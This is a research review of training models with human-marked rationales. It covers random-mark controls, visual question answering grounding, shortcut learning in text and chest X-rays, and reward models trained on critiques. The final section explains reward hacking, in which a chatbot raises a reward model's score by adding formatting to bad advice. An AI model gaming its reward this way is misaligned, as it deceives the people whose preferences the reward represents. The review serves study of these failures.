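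The two models highlighted different words, so these tests compare the quality of two sets of highlights. They don't show whether guidance increased reliance on the words people marked. Testing that would require deleting the same marked words from both models' inputs.

Eilertsen and colleagues also list results for older models that Mathew and colleagues had guided in 2021. Some of these results include a check with LIME, which removes words in many combinations and fits a simple model to the changes in output. In a recurrent network (a design older than the Transformer), guidance raised a score for how well attention ranked the marked words from 0.643 to 0.841, but the same score under LIME rose only from 0.650 to 0.685. Ferreira and colleagues found the same pattern on another task and with another kind of network. In BERT, guidance lowered the score under both methods, even though its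 immediate aim was to make attention match the marked words.

### Trusting the non-guided methods

A rise in AUC under DecompX is evidence of greater reliance on the marked words only if DecompX is faithful. Ferreira and colleagues tested the faithfulness of their methods by removing words, but only on ordinary classifiers. Guidance could change how well a method describes the model.

When they trained on the attention loss alone, with no task loss, ALTI rose from 59.0 to 78.2 while DecompX without the head fell from 57.5 to 53.0. These models are an extreme case because they had not learned the task. Even so, checking them only with ALTI would have led to the opposite conclusion from checking them with DecompX.

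Non-guided methods can also miss a real change. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that the models' predictions showed reduced reliance on a planted shortcut, but SHAP scores did not reflect the reduction. An unchanged AUC under several methods is reasonable evidence that guidance had little effect, but it can't rule out a modest one.

### Changing the words

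A more direct test is to change the input and see how the output changes. In "A dull and lifeless film", a researcher could replace "film" with "movie" and, separately, "dull and lifeless" with "bright and lively". If guidance had worked, the guided classifier's output would change less than an ordinary classifier's after the first replacement and at least as much after the second.

Replacing words, where possible, is a better test of reliance than deleting them. Kamp and colleagues note that deletion often leaves incomplete, ungrammatical sentences on which models behave irregularly. A model's reaction to such a sentence could be mistaken for reliance on the missing word. Knowing which words to replace is harder. Ferreira and colleagues used natural reviews with no planted shortcut, so they had no single feature whose influence they could expect to fall.

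Dembinsky and colleagues could run such a test because they had built their own images, and one of their cases shows what the test adds to attribution scores. The shortcut was a coloured patch that matched the label in 95% of training images, and they combined all their training methods, including two that changed the inputs. The model became more accurate on images where the patch no longer predicted the label. It also did better on clothing alone and worse on the patch alone, and its attributions moved strongly toward the clothing. Yet the attributions became worse at ranking pixels by their effect on the output. They infer that the attributions had moved further toward the clothing than the model's behaviour had.

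For text, the closest equivalent to this test is the contrast sets in *ER-TEST*, where guiding gradient times input improved results on the film review sets. Ferreira and colleagues used the same guided method, pretrained model and form of loss, but DecompX's results hardly changed. DecompX may have missed a real increase in reliance on the decisive words. Or the explanation loss may have helped for reasons that had little to do with which words people marked, in which case marking words at random should help about as much.

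## Whether the gains depend on what people marked

Researchers can test whether the gains depend on what people marked by training two versions of a model with the same data and the same explanation loss. One version uses the human rationales, and the other, as a control, uses words or image regions picked at random. Researchers then compare both with a model trained on labels alone.

Suppose training on human marks raises accuracy from 80% to 85%. If training on random marks leaves it at 80%, the gain must come from what people marked. If random marks also raise it to 85%, the gain doesn't show that the model has learned better reasons, because random marks contain no reasons. The extra loss may just make it harder for the model to memorise its training data.

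Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the two versions work the same way, though. Human marks could improve the model's reasons while random marks reduce overfitting, and each effect could happen to raise accuracy by five points. Random marks can overlap with human ones by chance, so some researchers also use inverted marks, which push attribution toward the parts that people considered irrelevant.

Stacey and colleagues ran a control of this kind when they shuffled the attention targets. Shuffling lowered accuracy, so the content of the marks mattered in that experiment. The best-known use of the control, on questions about pictures, had the opposite result.

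### Questions about pictures

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a picture and a question such as "Is this food sweet?" and chooses an answer. Models often neglect the picture because the wording of a question makes some answers much more likely than others. The VQA-CPv2 dataset is meant to expose this by giving the answers to each type of question different frequencies in the training and test sets. For example, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training set but less common in the test set.

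Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, studied two methods that are supposed to make a model rely on the relevant parts of a picture, which researchers call visual grounding. The underlying model, UpDn, represents a picture as a set of regions, each described by a list of numbers. Both methods use input gradients to measure how sensitive an answer's probability is to each region:

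- *HINT* ranks the regions by how much attention people paid to them. Its loss penalises the model when its sensitivities put two regions in the opposite order.
- *SCR* uses people's written explanations to divide the regions into influential and non-influential ones. It penalises the model if the correct answer is more sensitive to a non-influential region than to an influential one. It adds a penalty if the region that matters most for the correct answer matters even more for a wrong one.

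Shrestha and colleagues trained each method with human cues, with inverted cues (one minus the human score) and with random scores. In one random version, they drew new scores on every pass through the data, so the model never had a consistent set of regions to learn from. They also tried adding a penalty that uses no cues to the ordinary task loss. This penalty trains the model to give every possible answer, including the correct one, a score of zero.

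| Training | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9% | 48.2% |
| HINT, inverted cues | 71.2% | 48.0% |
| HINT, new random cues on each pass | 71.9% | 48.1% |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9% | 49.1% |
| SCR, inverted cues | 75.7% | 49.2% |
| SCR, new random cues on each pass | 69.6% | 49.2% |
| Zero-score penalty on 1% of the data | 78.0% | 48.9% |

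The figures are averages of five runs, and the differences between human, inverted and random cues were not statistically significant. Every method that raised test accuracy also lowered training accuracy, by 6 to 14 points. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the gains come from regularisation, which weakens the model's tendency to give the answers that were common in training.

Two other results support them. HINT with human cues reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% when the answer frequencies were the same in training and test. Nearly all the improvement on VQA-CPv2 was on yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with human cues and to 67.2% with inverted ones. On questions with a number as the answer, which often require the model to find and count objects, HINT with human cues raised accuracy only from 12.0% to 13.8%.

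*Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021) also tests HINT with inverted annotations and suggests that such methods may exploit an "inverse language bias". The test set reverses some of the answer frequencies in the training set, so a model can score higher by favouring answers that were rare in training, without making better use of the picture.

HINT also had little success at grounding. For 70% of its correct answers, and 80% of SCR's, the region with the highest sensitivity was not among the three that people considered most relevant. These were still the best results for any version of each method, so the human cues had some effect. But the average rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and the human scores was only 0.10 with HINT, compared with 0.01 for the original model.

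The control shows that HINT's accuracy gain didn't require human cues. But HINT did so little to change which regions the model relied on that the experiment provides little evidence about whether better grounding would help.

The totals were equal partly because differences between question types cancelled out. On questions whose answer was neither yes/no nor a number, SCR was correct 48.0% of the time with human cues, 46.4% with inverted cues and 45.1% with random cues. On yes/no questions, it was correct 70.3% of the time with human cues, 73.4% with inverted cues and 74.7% with random cues. Human cues may therefore have helped a little on the questions that are hardest to guess.

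### Bad cues and easy tests

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that experiments like these underestimate grounding methods because the data are faulty. The model receives only an object detector's output, not the picture itself, and the detector misses some objects and misidentifies others. If the question is what animal is in the picture and the detector has misidentified the cow, the explanation loss trains the model to rely on a region for which the detector's output contains no information about a cow.

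They measured the problem on GQA, a dataset with detailed annotations of the objects in each picture. Only 30% of the training questions had all the relevant information in the model's input. Researchers also usually decide which detected objects are relevant by position alone. This method marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but only 2.6 when the content had to match too. More than half of the cues marked as relevant were therefore wrong, which would make training on them more like training on random cues.

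Reich and Schultz corrected the training inputs by adding missing objects and fixing wrong descriptions. They then tested UpDn on questions with changed answer frequencies, counting only those for which the detector had found everything relevant. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained on the same inputs without guidance:

| Method | Original inputs | Corrected inputs, cues matched by position | Corrected inputs, cues matched by position and content |
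|---|---|---|---|
| HINT | −1.1 | +0.9 | +1.6 |
| SCR | +0.2 | +1.4 | +1.8 |
| Guided attention | −0.7 | +1.5 | +3.6 |

More accurate cues produced larger gains, which is some evidence that their content matters. But the comparison doesn't include random or inverted cues, so part of each gain could still come from regularisation. The benefits were inconsistent on a second dataset, VQA-HAT, where the cues come from people who sharpened parts of a blurred picture to answer a question. Reich and Schultz think this may be because VQA-HAT's object annotations are sparse and its questions depend more on common sense. Their correction requires knowing what is in each picture, so they offer it mainly as a tool for analysis.

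In a second paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), Reich and Schultz question the tests themselves. They checked whether each of UpDn's answers on VQA-CPv2 depended on the relevant objects. The model answered 36% of the questions correctly with poor grounding and only 14% correctly with good grounding. If a model can pass the test without using the right part of the picture, a higher score is weak evidence of better grounding. For the same reason, the equal scores that Shrestha and colleagues found are weak evidence that grounding is useless.

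Reich and Schultz built an alternative test by changing the relevant object in the model's input, for example from a cat to a dog, so that the same question had a different correct answer. On this test, UpDn gave correct but poorly grounded answers to only 3.7% of questions.

In *Attention in Reasoning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) replaced the attention of an already trained UpDn model with random maps, and accuracy fell by 7.4 points. Replacing it with maps of the relevant objects raised accuracy by 8.0 points. These results show that the trained model needs attention on useful objects to answer well, but not what happens when a model trains with random cues and can adapt to them.

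The same researchers also compared several ways of guiding attention during training. Guiding it toward human-like attention lowered UpDn's accuracy on GQA from 51.3% to 50.0%, while guiding it toward objects identified from language raised accuracy to 53.0%. So the choice of target may matter, though the methods also differed in other ways. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) answer Shrestha and colleagues more directly in *VisFIS*. Their combination of several losses improved accuracy with human marks but not with random ones.

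### Random words as rationales

Herrewijnen and colleagues applied the control to text. They guided last-layer attention in BERT and in DeBERTa, a later Transformer, on four datasets covering film reviews, hate speech and opinions on political topics. For each text, they randomly picked as many unmarked words as people had marked, or all the unmarked words if there were too few. Their random marks were therefore close to inverted ones. In another version, the extra loss encouraged the model to spread its attention evenly over the whole text.

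This table gives F1 scores for BERT trained on 500 long film reviews, averaged over three seeds:

| Explanation loss | Film reviews, human marks | Film reviews, random marks | Yelp, human marks | Yelp, random marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on unmarked words | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
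| Mean squared error | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Order loss | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

With labels alone, BERT scored 0.74 on film reviews and 0.53 on Yelp. Averaged over the five losses, human marks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76, and random marks raised them to 0.87 and 0.74. Random marks therefore gave nearly all of the gain that human marks did. The loss that spread attention evenly gave 0.73 and 0.53, so not every extra loss raised the scores.

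Guidance helped most when there was little training data. With all 1,472 film reviews, BERT scored 0.92 when trained on labels alone and between 0.88 and 0.95 with guidance. When DeBERTa was trained on all the reviews, guidance worsened its performance on other sources. Its F1 on a set of consumer product reviews fell from 0.64 to between 0.35 and 0.54, whether the marks were human or random.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suspected that the extra loss adds noise to training, which makes overfitting harder. To check this, they shuffled the labels among the training reviews. A review's words are then unrelated to its label, so a model can fit the training data only by memorising it. When trained on labels alone, BERT began to overfit after about 100 steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The guided models did not, and their losses followed similar paths with human and random marks.

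This supports the noise explanation but doesn't prove that less memorisation caused the better scores on real labels. The noise explanation would also explain why Stacey and colleagues got a different result from shuffled targets. They had about 550,000 training examples, so there was probably much less overfitting to prevent, and misleading targets could only do harm. The same explanation may apply to the sentiment classifiers that Ferreira and colleagues studied, which did somewhat better on unfamiliar text although DecompX showed no greater reliance on the marked words.

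### A planted punctuation cue

On ordinary reviews, a model already learns from the labels that words such as "dull" are negative, so marking those words adds little. Human marks should be more useful when the model could rely on a shortcut instead of the words. Herrewijnen and colleagues created such a shortcut by changing the punctuation in 25%, 50% or 75% of 500 long film reviews. In the altered positive reviews, they changed every full stop and question mark to an exclamation mark. In the altered negative reviews, they changed every full stop and exclamation mark to a question mark.

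They tested the models on reviews with the same cue, on unaltered reviews, and on reviews with the cue reversed, so that positive reviews had question marks and negative ones had exclamation marks. A model that ignores punctuation should do equally well on all three. A model that follows only the punctuation will get almost every reversed review wrong and score near zero, whereas guessing would score about 0.5.

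The table gives F1 scores for models trained on reviews of which 75% contained the cue. The explanation loss was mean squared error for BERT and mean absolute error for DeBERTa.

| Model | Training | Same cue | Unaltered text | Reversed cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Labels only | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| BERT | Human marks | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| BERT | Random marks | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| DeBERTa | Labels only | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
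| DeBERTa | Human marks | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| DeBERTa | Random marks | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.20 |

For BERT on unaltered text, the human marks made a large difference and the random marks made almost none, so the gain must depend on which words people marked. General regularisation can't explain this, and neither can just moving attention off the punctuation, because the random marks also excluded exclamation marks and question marks. The result fits the original argument that rationales supply information the labels lack.

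Yet BERT still got nearly every review wrong when the cue was reversed. A simple scoring rule shows how both results can be true. Suppose a classifier adds up a score and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. An exclamation mark adds 4, and after ordinary training the words add nothing. Now suppose guidance teaches the classifier to subtract 1 for "dull and lifeless":

- For "A dull and lifeless film.", the total is −1, and the classifier correctly predicts "negative". Before guidance it was 0, and the classifier could only guess.
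- For "A dull and lifeless film!", the total is 4 − 1 = 3, and the classifier still predicts "positive".

Even if guidance also halved the weight of the exclamation mark, the total would be 2 − 1 = 1 and the prediction would still be wrong. A good score on unaltered text therefore shows that a model can use the words when the shortcut is absent, but the model may still rely on the shortcut when it is present. The reversed cue is a stricter test because the words have to outweigh the punctuation, so it can miss a partial reduction in reliance.

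DeBERTa did cross that threshold on some reviews. Its score of 0.37 with human marks is an improvement on 0.05 but still below chance, so the punctuation usually still determined its predictions. The lead over random marks is also uncertain, because the standard deviation across the three seeds was 0.24 with human marks and 0.03 with random ones.

The choice of loss also mattered. For BERT on unaltered text, human marks gave higher scores than random marks with every one of the five losses except order loss (0.76 against 0.77). For DeBERTa on reversed cues, human marks gave clearly higher scores than random marks only with mean absolute error and order loss, and with order loss the model also became much worse on unaltered text. With the other three losses, human and random marks gave the same scores.

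Results at other settings fit the idea that guidance weakens a shortcut by degrees. When only 25% of the training reviews contained the cue, BERT guided by human marks and the squared-error loss scored 0.27 on reversed cues, compared with 0.07 for labels alone and 0.09 for random marks. When half of the reviews contained the cue, a larger λ improved the score on reversed cues with human marks. A developer who chooses a small λ because it gives the best accuracy on ordinary data could therefore miss much of the benefit.

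Agreement with the human marks barely improved when measured with SHAP. When BERT's score on unaltered text rose from 0.55 to 0.83, the AUC for this agreement rose from 49 to 69 using attention, but only from 54 to 55 using SHAP. For DeBERTa, the SHAP AUC rose from 56 to 57.

This may be partly because AUC is a poor measure of a change in a few words. The long reviews average 489 tokens, of which people marked 33, leaving 456 unmarked. If 25 of the unmarked tokens were punctuation marks, and training moved them all from above every marked word to below, changing nothing else, the AUC would rise by only 25/456, or about 5 points. A partial reduction would raise it by less, and random variation between runs could easily hide the change. Comparing predictions before and after reversing the punctuation avoids this problem.

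## Whether using human-marked features makes a model more robust

Even if guidance makes a model rely on the features people marked, the model may do no better on unfamiliar data, because the marks may be incomplete or include the shortcut. The sentiment classifiers that relied most on marked words were less accurate than ordinary ones, but a rule had produced those marks, and nobody had planted a shortcut. A better test would use more carefully chosen marks and a known difference between the training and test data.

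### X-rays with masks

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, ran such a test on chest X-rays. They started from the assumption that a model that generalises well will base its predictions on the anatomy a doctor would use. They planted a shortcut in each of two tasks:

- For enlarged hearts, they combined two hospital collections. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection, and in testing 90% came from the other. The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image, where the collections visibly differed.
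- For pneumonia, they used X-rays taken from the front and from the back. In training, 90% of the sick patients had one view, and in testing 90% had the other. The masks were boxes around the signs of disease.

They compared ordinary training with five methods:

- *Masked* training shuffles the pixels outside the mask. At test time the network gets the whole image.
- *ActDiff* penalises the distance between the network's internal vectors for the whole image and for the masked one.
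- *Adversarial* training adds a second network that tries to tell from those vectors whether an image was masked, and trains the first network to prevent this.
- *GradMask* penalises the gradient, outside the mask, of the difference between the two class scores.
- The last method is the 2017 gradient penalty.

In the table below, AUC is the share of sick–healthy pairs that the network ranks correctly (0.5 for guessing). To measure attribution, Viviano and colleagues blanked out one square of each image at a time and recorded the change in output. They then selected the highest-scoring pixels, taking as many as the mask contained. Overlap is the area this selection and the mask share, divided by the area they cover together.

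| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Better attributions often didn't come with better generalisation. On the heart task, masked training gave the highest AUC but the lowest overlap between attributions and human-marked regions. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 but halved the overlap. Both measures improved on a synthetic task where a small box in the corner revealed the answer. Viviano and colleagues now doubt that attribution maps can show whether a model has overfitted.

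The pneumonia results are weaker evidence for this than they look. Overlap was very low for every method. Even an ordinary network trained without the planted shortcut, with an AUC of 0.76, had an overlap of only 0.11, so a fall from 0.08 to 0.04 may mean little. On hearts, most of the differences in AUC were no larger than the variation between runs.

The gains may also be overstated, because Viviano and colleagues tuned each method on validation images with the same reversal as the test images. A developer who didn't know about the shortcut couldn't do this. Without a planted shortcut, no method helped much and some made the model worse, such as ActDiff, which lowered the AUC for pneumonia from 0.76 to 0.60. Dembinsky and colleagues also found no noteworthy gain on images without a shortcut.

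The masked networks still had high attributions outside the mask, although they were trained without the real pixels there. Viviano and colleagues think this is because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so a filter learned inside the mask can respond to something outside it. They also point out that none of these methods is guaranteed to remove a shortcut inside the mask.

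### Shortcuts inside the marked region

X-rays can have the same problem as the coloured digits, where the shortcut and the relevant features were in the same pixels. X-ray machines differ in contrast and noise, which affect the lung area of the image as much as its edges.

Suppose every image has the same mask, and a classifier's score is the average brightness of the n marked pixels. The gradient is 1/n at each marked pixel and zero elsewhere. A penalty on the gradient at unmarked pixels is therefore zero, and the attributions match the mask perfectly under a loss that compares the two. But if most of the sick patients went to a hospital whose images are brighter, the classifier has only learned to recognise the hospital.

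Something like this seems to have happened with models that diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, studied a popular dataset in which images of infected patients came from different online collections than images of uninfected patients. Four networks trained on it detected 77% to 87% of infections in test images from the same dataset, and at least 96% of their positive predictions were correct. On images from a Spanish image bank, they detected 44% to 55% of infections, and only 56% to 61% of their positive predictions were correct.

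Dhont and colleagues then set every pixel outside the lungs to zero in training and testing. Results on the original dataset hardly changed. On the Spanish images, two of the networks detected more infections, but only 61% to 63% of positive predictions were correct. Training on the Spanish bank alone, which supplied both infected and uninfected patients, gave weaker but more consistent results across the two datasets.

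They attribute the remaining bias to overall differences in intensity, such as contrast and noise. They inferred this by elimination and didn't alter the contrast to see whether the predictions changed. The model could also have used the shape of the lungs, which was still visible, and the patients may have differed in age or general health. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, also found a strong bias from the source of the images after cropping them to the lungs.

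A shortcut can also be an object next to the disease. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) reports that classifiers for a collapsed lung did well when the image showed a chest tube and failed when it didn't. Doctors insert the tube to treat the condition, so a radiologist's box around the collapsed lung could easily include it.

Tests of explanation regularisation often deliberately exclude cases where the shortcut overlaps the relevant features. When Tao and Shokri planted coloured squares in photographs of animals, they made sure that the squares never covered the marked region. Success on such images doesn't show what happens when the two overlap.

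### Explanations that are plausible and faithful

The best evidence that human marks can improve robustness comes from VisFIS, which Ying and colleagues tested on questions about pictures. VisFIS adds four losses to the ordinary task loss:

- *Sufficiency* replaces the unmarked objects with a neutral value and trains the model to give the correct answer from the marked ones.
- *Uncertainty* replaces the marked objects and trains the model to give every possible answer the same probability.
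- *Invariance* penalises attribution on unmarked objects.
- *Plausibility* rewards similarity between the attributions and the human marks.

Sufficiency and uncertainty change the model's input, while invariance and plausibility act on its attributions. The table shows the UpDn model's accuracy on questions whose types were much more or less common than in training. CLEVR-XAI consists of computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, with the relevant features marked exactly.

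| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Hiding random objects | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| VisFIS, human marks | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random marks | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

Random marks lowered accuracy, so the gains depend on what people marked. The gains were smaller for LXMERT, a stronger model, whose accuracy on CLEVR-XAI rose from 73.8% to 74.8%.

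Each loss also helped by itself. On CLEVR-XAI, the plausibility loss alone raised UpDn's accuracy by 4.8 points, and the sufficiency loss alone raised it by 4.1. Dembinsky and colleagues, who used the same four losses on pictures of clothing, gained much less from the plausibility loss and found that combining the losses sometimes cancelled their benefits. The results differ possibly because UpDn receives a short list of objects, and guiding a model among a few objects may be easier than guiding it among thousands of pixels.

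Yet the most accurate version of UpDn didn't have the most plausible explanations. The rank correlation between UpDn's attributions and the human marks was 0.29 after ordinary training, 0.37 with the plausibility loss alone and 0.23 with all four losses. Across all the UpDn models trained on CLEVR-XAI, average plausibility correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.14).

Ying and colleagues looked for the reason in about four million individual predictions. They estimated how faithful each explanation was by keeping or removing the objects with the highest attributions and measuring the change in the model's confidence. Among the most faithful explanations, the model was correct about 90% of the time when the explanation agreed best with the human marks and about 12.5% of the time when it agreed least. Among the least faithful explanations, agreement with the human marks had essentially no relationship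 with accuracy.

We would expect this if using the right objects leads to right answers, since only a faithful explanation shows which objects the model used. But Ying and colleagues acknowledge that it is a correlation. A model that can't interpret a difficult question may both look at the wrong objects and answer wrongly, and guiding it toward the right objects might not help.

They also tested whether measures of correct reasoning on familiar data, such as accuracy with only the marked objects visible, could predict accuracy on the changed questions. Ordinary accuracy on familiar data had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the changed questions, and adding the reasoning measures gave 0.85. Ordinary accuracy was such a good predictor here that other measures could add little. The reasoning measures might be more useful where a strong shortcut inflates ordinary accuracy.

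### Incomplete marks

Even careful annotators leave things out. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) measured how much this matters in *What to Learn, and How*, using MultiRC, a task where a model reads a passage and a question and decides whether a proposed answer is correct. BERT was right 68% of the time when given the whole passage and 74% when given only the sentences people had marked.

They then altered the marks at random. Removing about 40% of the marked words eliminated the advantage over using the whole passage, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On two other datasets, the marks had to keep more than 90% of their words to be useful. The usual explanation loss for text doesn't account for missing marks, because it gives even a word that an annotator forgot a target of zero.

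Some human rationales made the model's answers worse. BERT answered 26% of the MultiRC examples wrongly when it saw only the marked sentences, and it would have answered about a quarter of these (about 7% of all examples) correctly with the whole passage. The annotator's choice of sentences isn't always the cause of such errors. In one fact-checking example, the model had to judge whether the film company Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The human rationale omitted the fact that the company belongs to a Chinese conglomerate, but a model that did select this fact still gave the wrong answer.

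Carton and colleagues used these findings to train models that first select a rationale and then answer. Standard training on human rationales gave 67.0% accuracy on MultiRC, slightly worse than ordinary BERT. Accuracy reached 71.2% when they penalised the model more heavily for missing words humans had marked, selected whole sentences, and tagged the selected words instead of hiding the rest. The gains over BERT on the other two datasets were 1.3 and 0.4 points, and the smaller gain wasn't statistically significant.

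These are the best results from dozens of versions, and they were measured on text from the same source as the training data, so they are weak evidence about robustness. Tagging also leaves the whole text visible, so the model doesn't have to rely on the tagged words. Ignoring the rationales that led BERT to a wrong answer didn't help, perhaps because it left fewer examples to learn from.

Kamp and colleagues tested whether sufficiency predicts which rationales are worth training on. They define sufficiency as the probability of the correct label given the full text minus its probability given only the marked words, so a value near zero means that the marked words are enough. They expected rationales with values near zero to help most in training, but across six tasks they found no significant relationship between sufficiency and how much the rationales helped.

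For individual texts, the result was often the opposite of what Kamp and colleagues expected. BERT was right much more often on the tenth of texts with the highest values, where the unmarked words contributed most, than on the tenth with the lowest. This is partly because a value of 0.8 is possible only if the model gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.8 from the full text, which means it is already right. The researchers conclude that the measure captures how the marked words interact with their context but indicates little about how useful those words are for training.

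On hate speech, they also found that marking every word chosen by any annotator mostly worked better than marking only the words chosen by all annotators. This fits the finding that omissions do more harm than extra words.

### Penalties on features nobody marked

Incomplete marks are also a problem for penalties, because a penalty treats a relevant feature that nobody marked the same way as a shortcut. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) studied this with linear models in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*. They divided the features into known causes of the outcome, unknown causes and shortcuts, and most of their methods penalised the weights on everything except the known causes. In a linear model, a feature's weight is the gradient of the output with respect to that feature, so penalising squared weights is the same as penalising squared gradients.

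A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the outcome is y = c + u, where c and u are independent and each has a variance of 1. In training, the shortcut s is always equal to u, but in testing it varies independently with the same variance. A person has marked only c, so training adds λ times the sum of the squared weights on u and s. The fitted weights are:

- 1 on c
- 1/(2 + λ) on u
- 1/(2 + λ) on s

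When λ is very small, u and the shortcut s each get a weight of about ½, and the mean squared error in testing is about ½. A larger λ reduces both weights equally, and the error rises toward 1. If the person had marked u as well, the penalty would apply only to s. The model would then put all the weight on u, and the error would be zero.

Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations. Every penalty removed the model's reliance on the shortcut when the shortcut was correlated only with known causes, but most failed when it was also correlated with unknown causes, and some made the model rely on it more. The exception was a method that penalises each feature according to its estimated effect on the outcome. But they had supplied an estimate of 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which practically identified the shortcut in advance.

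Penalties gave mixed results on real data. They worked well on coloured digits. On sentence pairs in which every contradiction contained a negation word, a penalty strong enough to reduce reliance on the shortcut also made predictions worse. In a small neural network, penalties on the first layer's weights failed even when the shortcut was correlated only with known causes. This may be because later layers can amplify a signal that small weights let through.

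### When matching the marks should help

Matching human marks should make a model more robust if the marks include everything the task requires, the shortcut lies outside them, and the attributions in the loss are faithful. The loss can then fall only if the model stops using the shortcut, and the model still has everything it needs to predict the label. The original Decoy MNIST, where the gradient penalty worked, comes close to meeting these conditions.

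Ghitu and colleagues report that their version of the gradient penalty can greatly reduce reliance on shortcuts with annotations on only 20% of the training images. A developer with a limited budget may therefore do better to mark some examples fully and carefully than to mark all of them roughly.

A developer can partly test these conditions. Training a separate classifier on the marked parts alone shows whether they contain enough information to predict the label. If that classifier does well on data from the same source but badly on data from another, as happened with the COVID-19 images, the marked region probably contains a shortcut. To test faithfulness, the developer can change the unmarked parts and check whether the guided model's output changes. The comparison between sources is the hardest test to arrange because it requires labelled data from a second source, but the same data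 can also be used to measure the guided model's robustness directly.

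## How reward models are trained on human critiques

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers so that the chatbot can learn from human preferences without a person reading every answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, and developers train the reward model to reproduce those choices. The chatbot then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is most useful for tasks such as giving advice or writing fiction, where a program can't check whether an answer is correct.

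A scalar reward model gives each answer a single number. The standard way to train one, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a probability. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the human choice:

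L_pref = −log σ( r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer) )

If the preferred answer scores 6 and the rejected one scores 4, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss is the same whatever caused the two-point difference. The rejected answer might contain a factual error, or it might be 100 words shorter and the model gives one point for every 50 words.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Zongqi Wang, Rui Wang et al., 2026) traces this problem to the labels, which record what people preferred but not why. If the preferred answers in a dataset are usually more detailed or more polite, the model learns to reward detail or politeness even where neither is relevant. Similarly, when either a lesion or a patch could explain the label "benign", the label did not indicate which one did.

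Length and formatting are the best-known shortcuts. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the formatting shortcut with a person who writes that their presentation went terribly. One answer offers sympathy and a bulleted list of advice, and the other is a clinical paragraph about the amygdala. The first answer is better because it is kinder, but a reward model can prefer it because bullet points are easy to scan. A chatbot trained with that reward model could then raise its score by adding bullet points to bad advice, which researchers call reward hacking.

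A model that reads both answers together can also rely on their order. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, on HelpSteer3, a public collection of expert comparisons with written reasons. The model picked the preferred answer in 63.9% of pairs in their original order, but it was right in both orders for only 45.2% of pairs. A scalar model that scores each answer separately can't rely on order.

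### Three designs

One way to use critiques is to keep the scalar score and train the same network to write critiques as an extra task:

L = L_pref + λ L_critique

L_critique is high when the network gives a low probability to the words of a human critique. Combined with the loss on the score, it forms a joint loss like the one in explanation regularisation. The two losses apply to different outputs, so the critiques could improve while the score still depended on length, even though developers may hope that learning to write about accuracy or tone will make the score depend on those qualities too.

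Instead of outputting a score, a generative reward model reads the prompt and both answers, writes a critique, and then states a verdict. In the most common form of training, the model writes several judgements of the same pair. Each judgement gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human choice and 0 otherwise, regardless of the human's reasons. Training then makes the judgements with above-average rewards more likely.

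The third design also uses a generative model, but its reward depends on the critique as well as the verdict. The main argument for it is that a verdict alone is too easy to get right, since a guess between two possible verdicts is correct half the time. Zongqi Wang and colleagues contrast this with mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the correct number.

In one study, correct verdicts came with flawed critiques 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised reward model. A critique counted as flawed if its points did not agree well enough with a human critique. On mathematics problems, correct answers almost never came with flawed reasoning. Verdict-only training rewards a correct verdict in full even when the critique is flawed.

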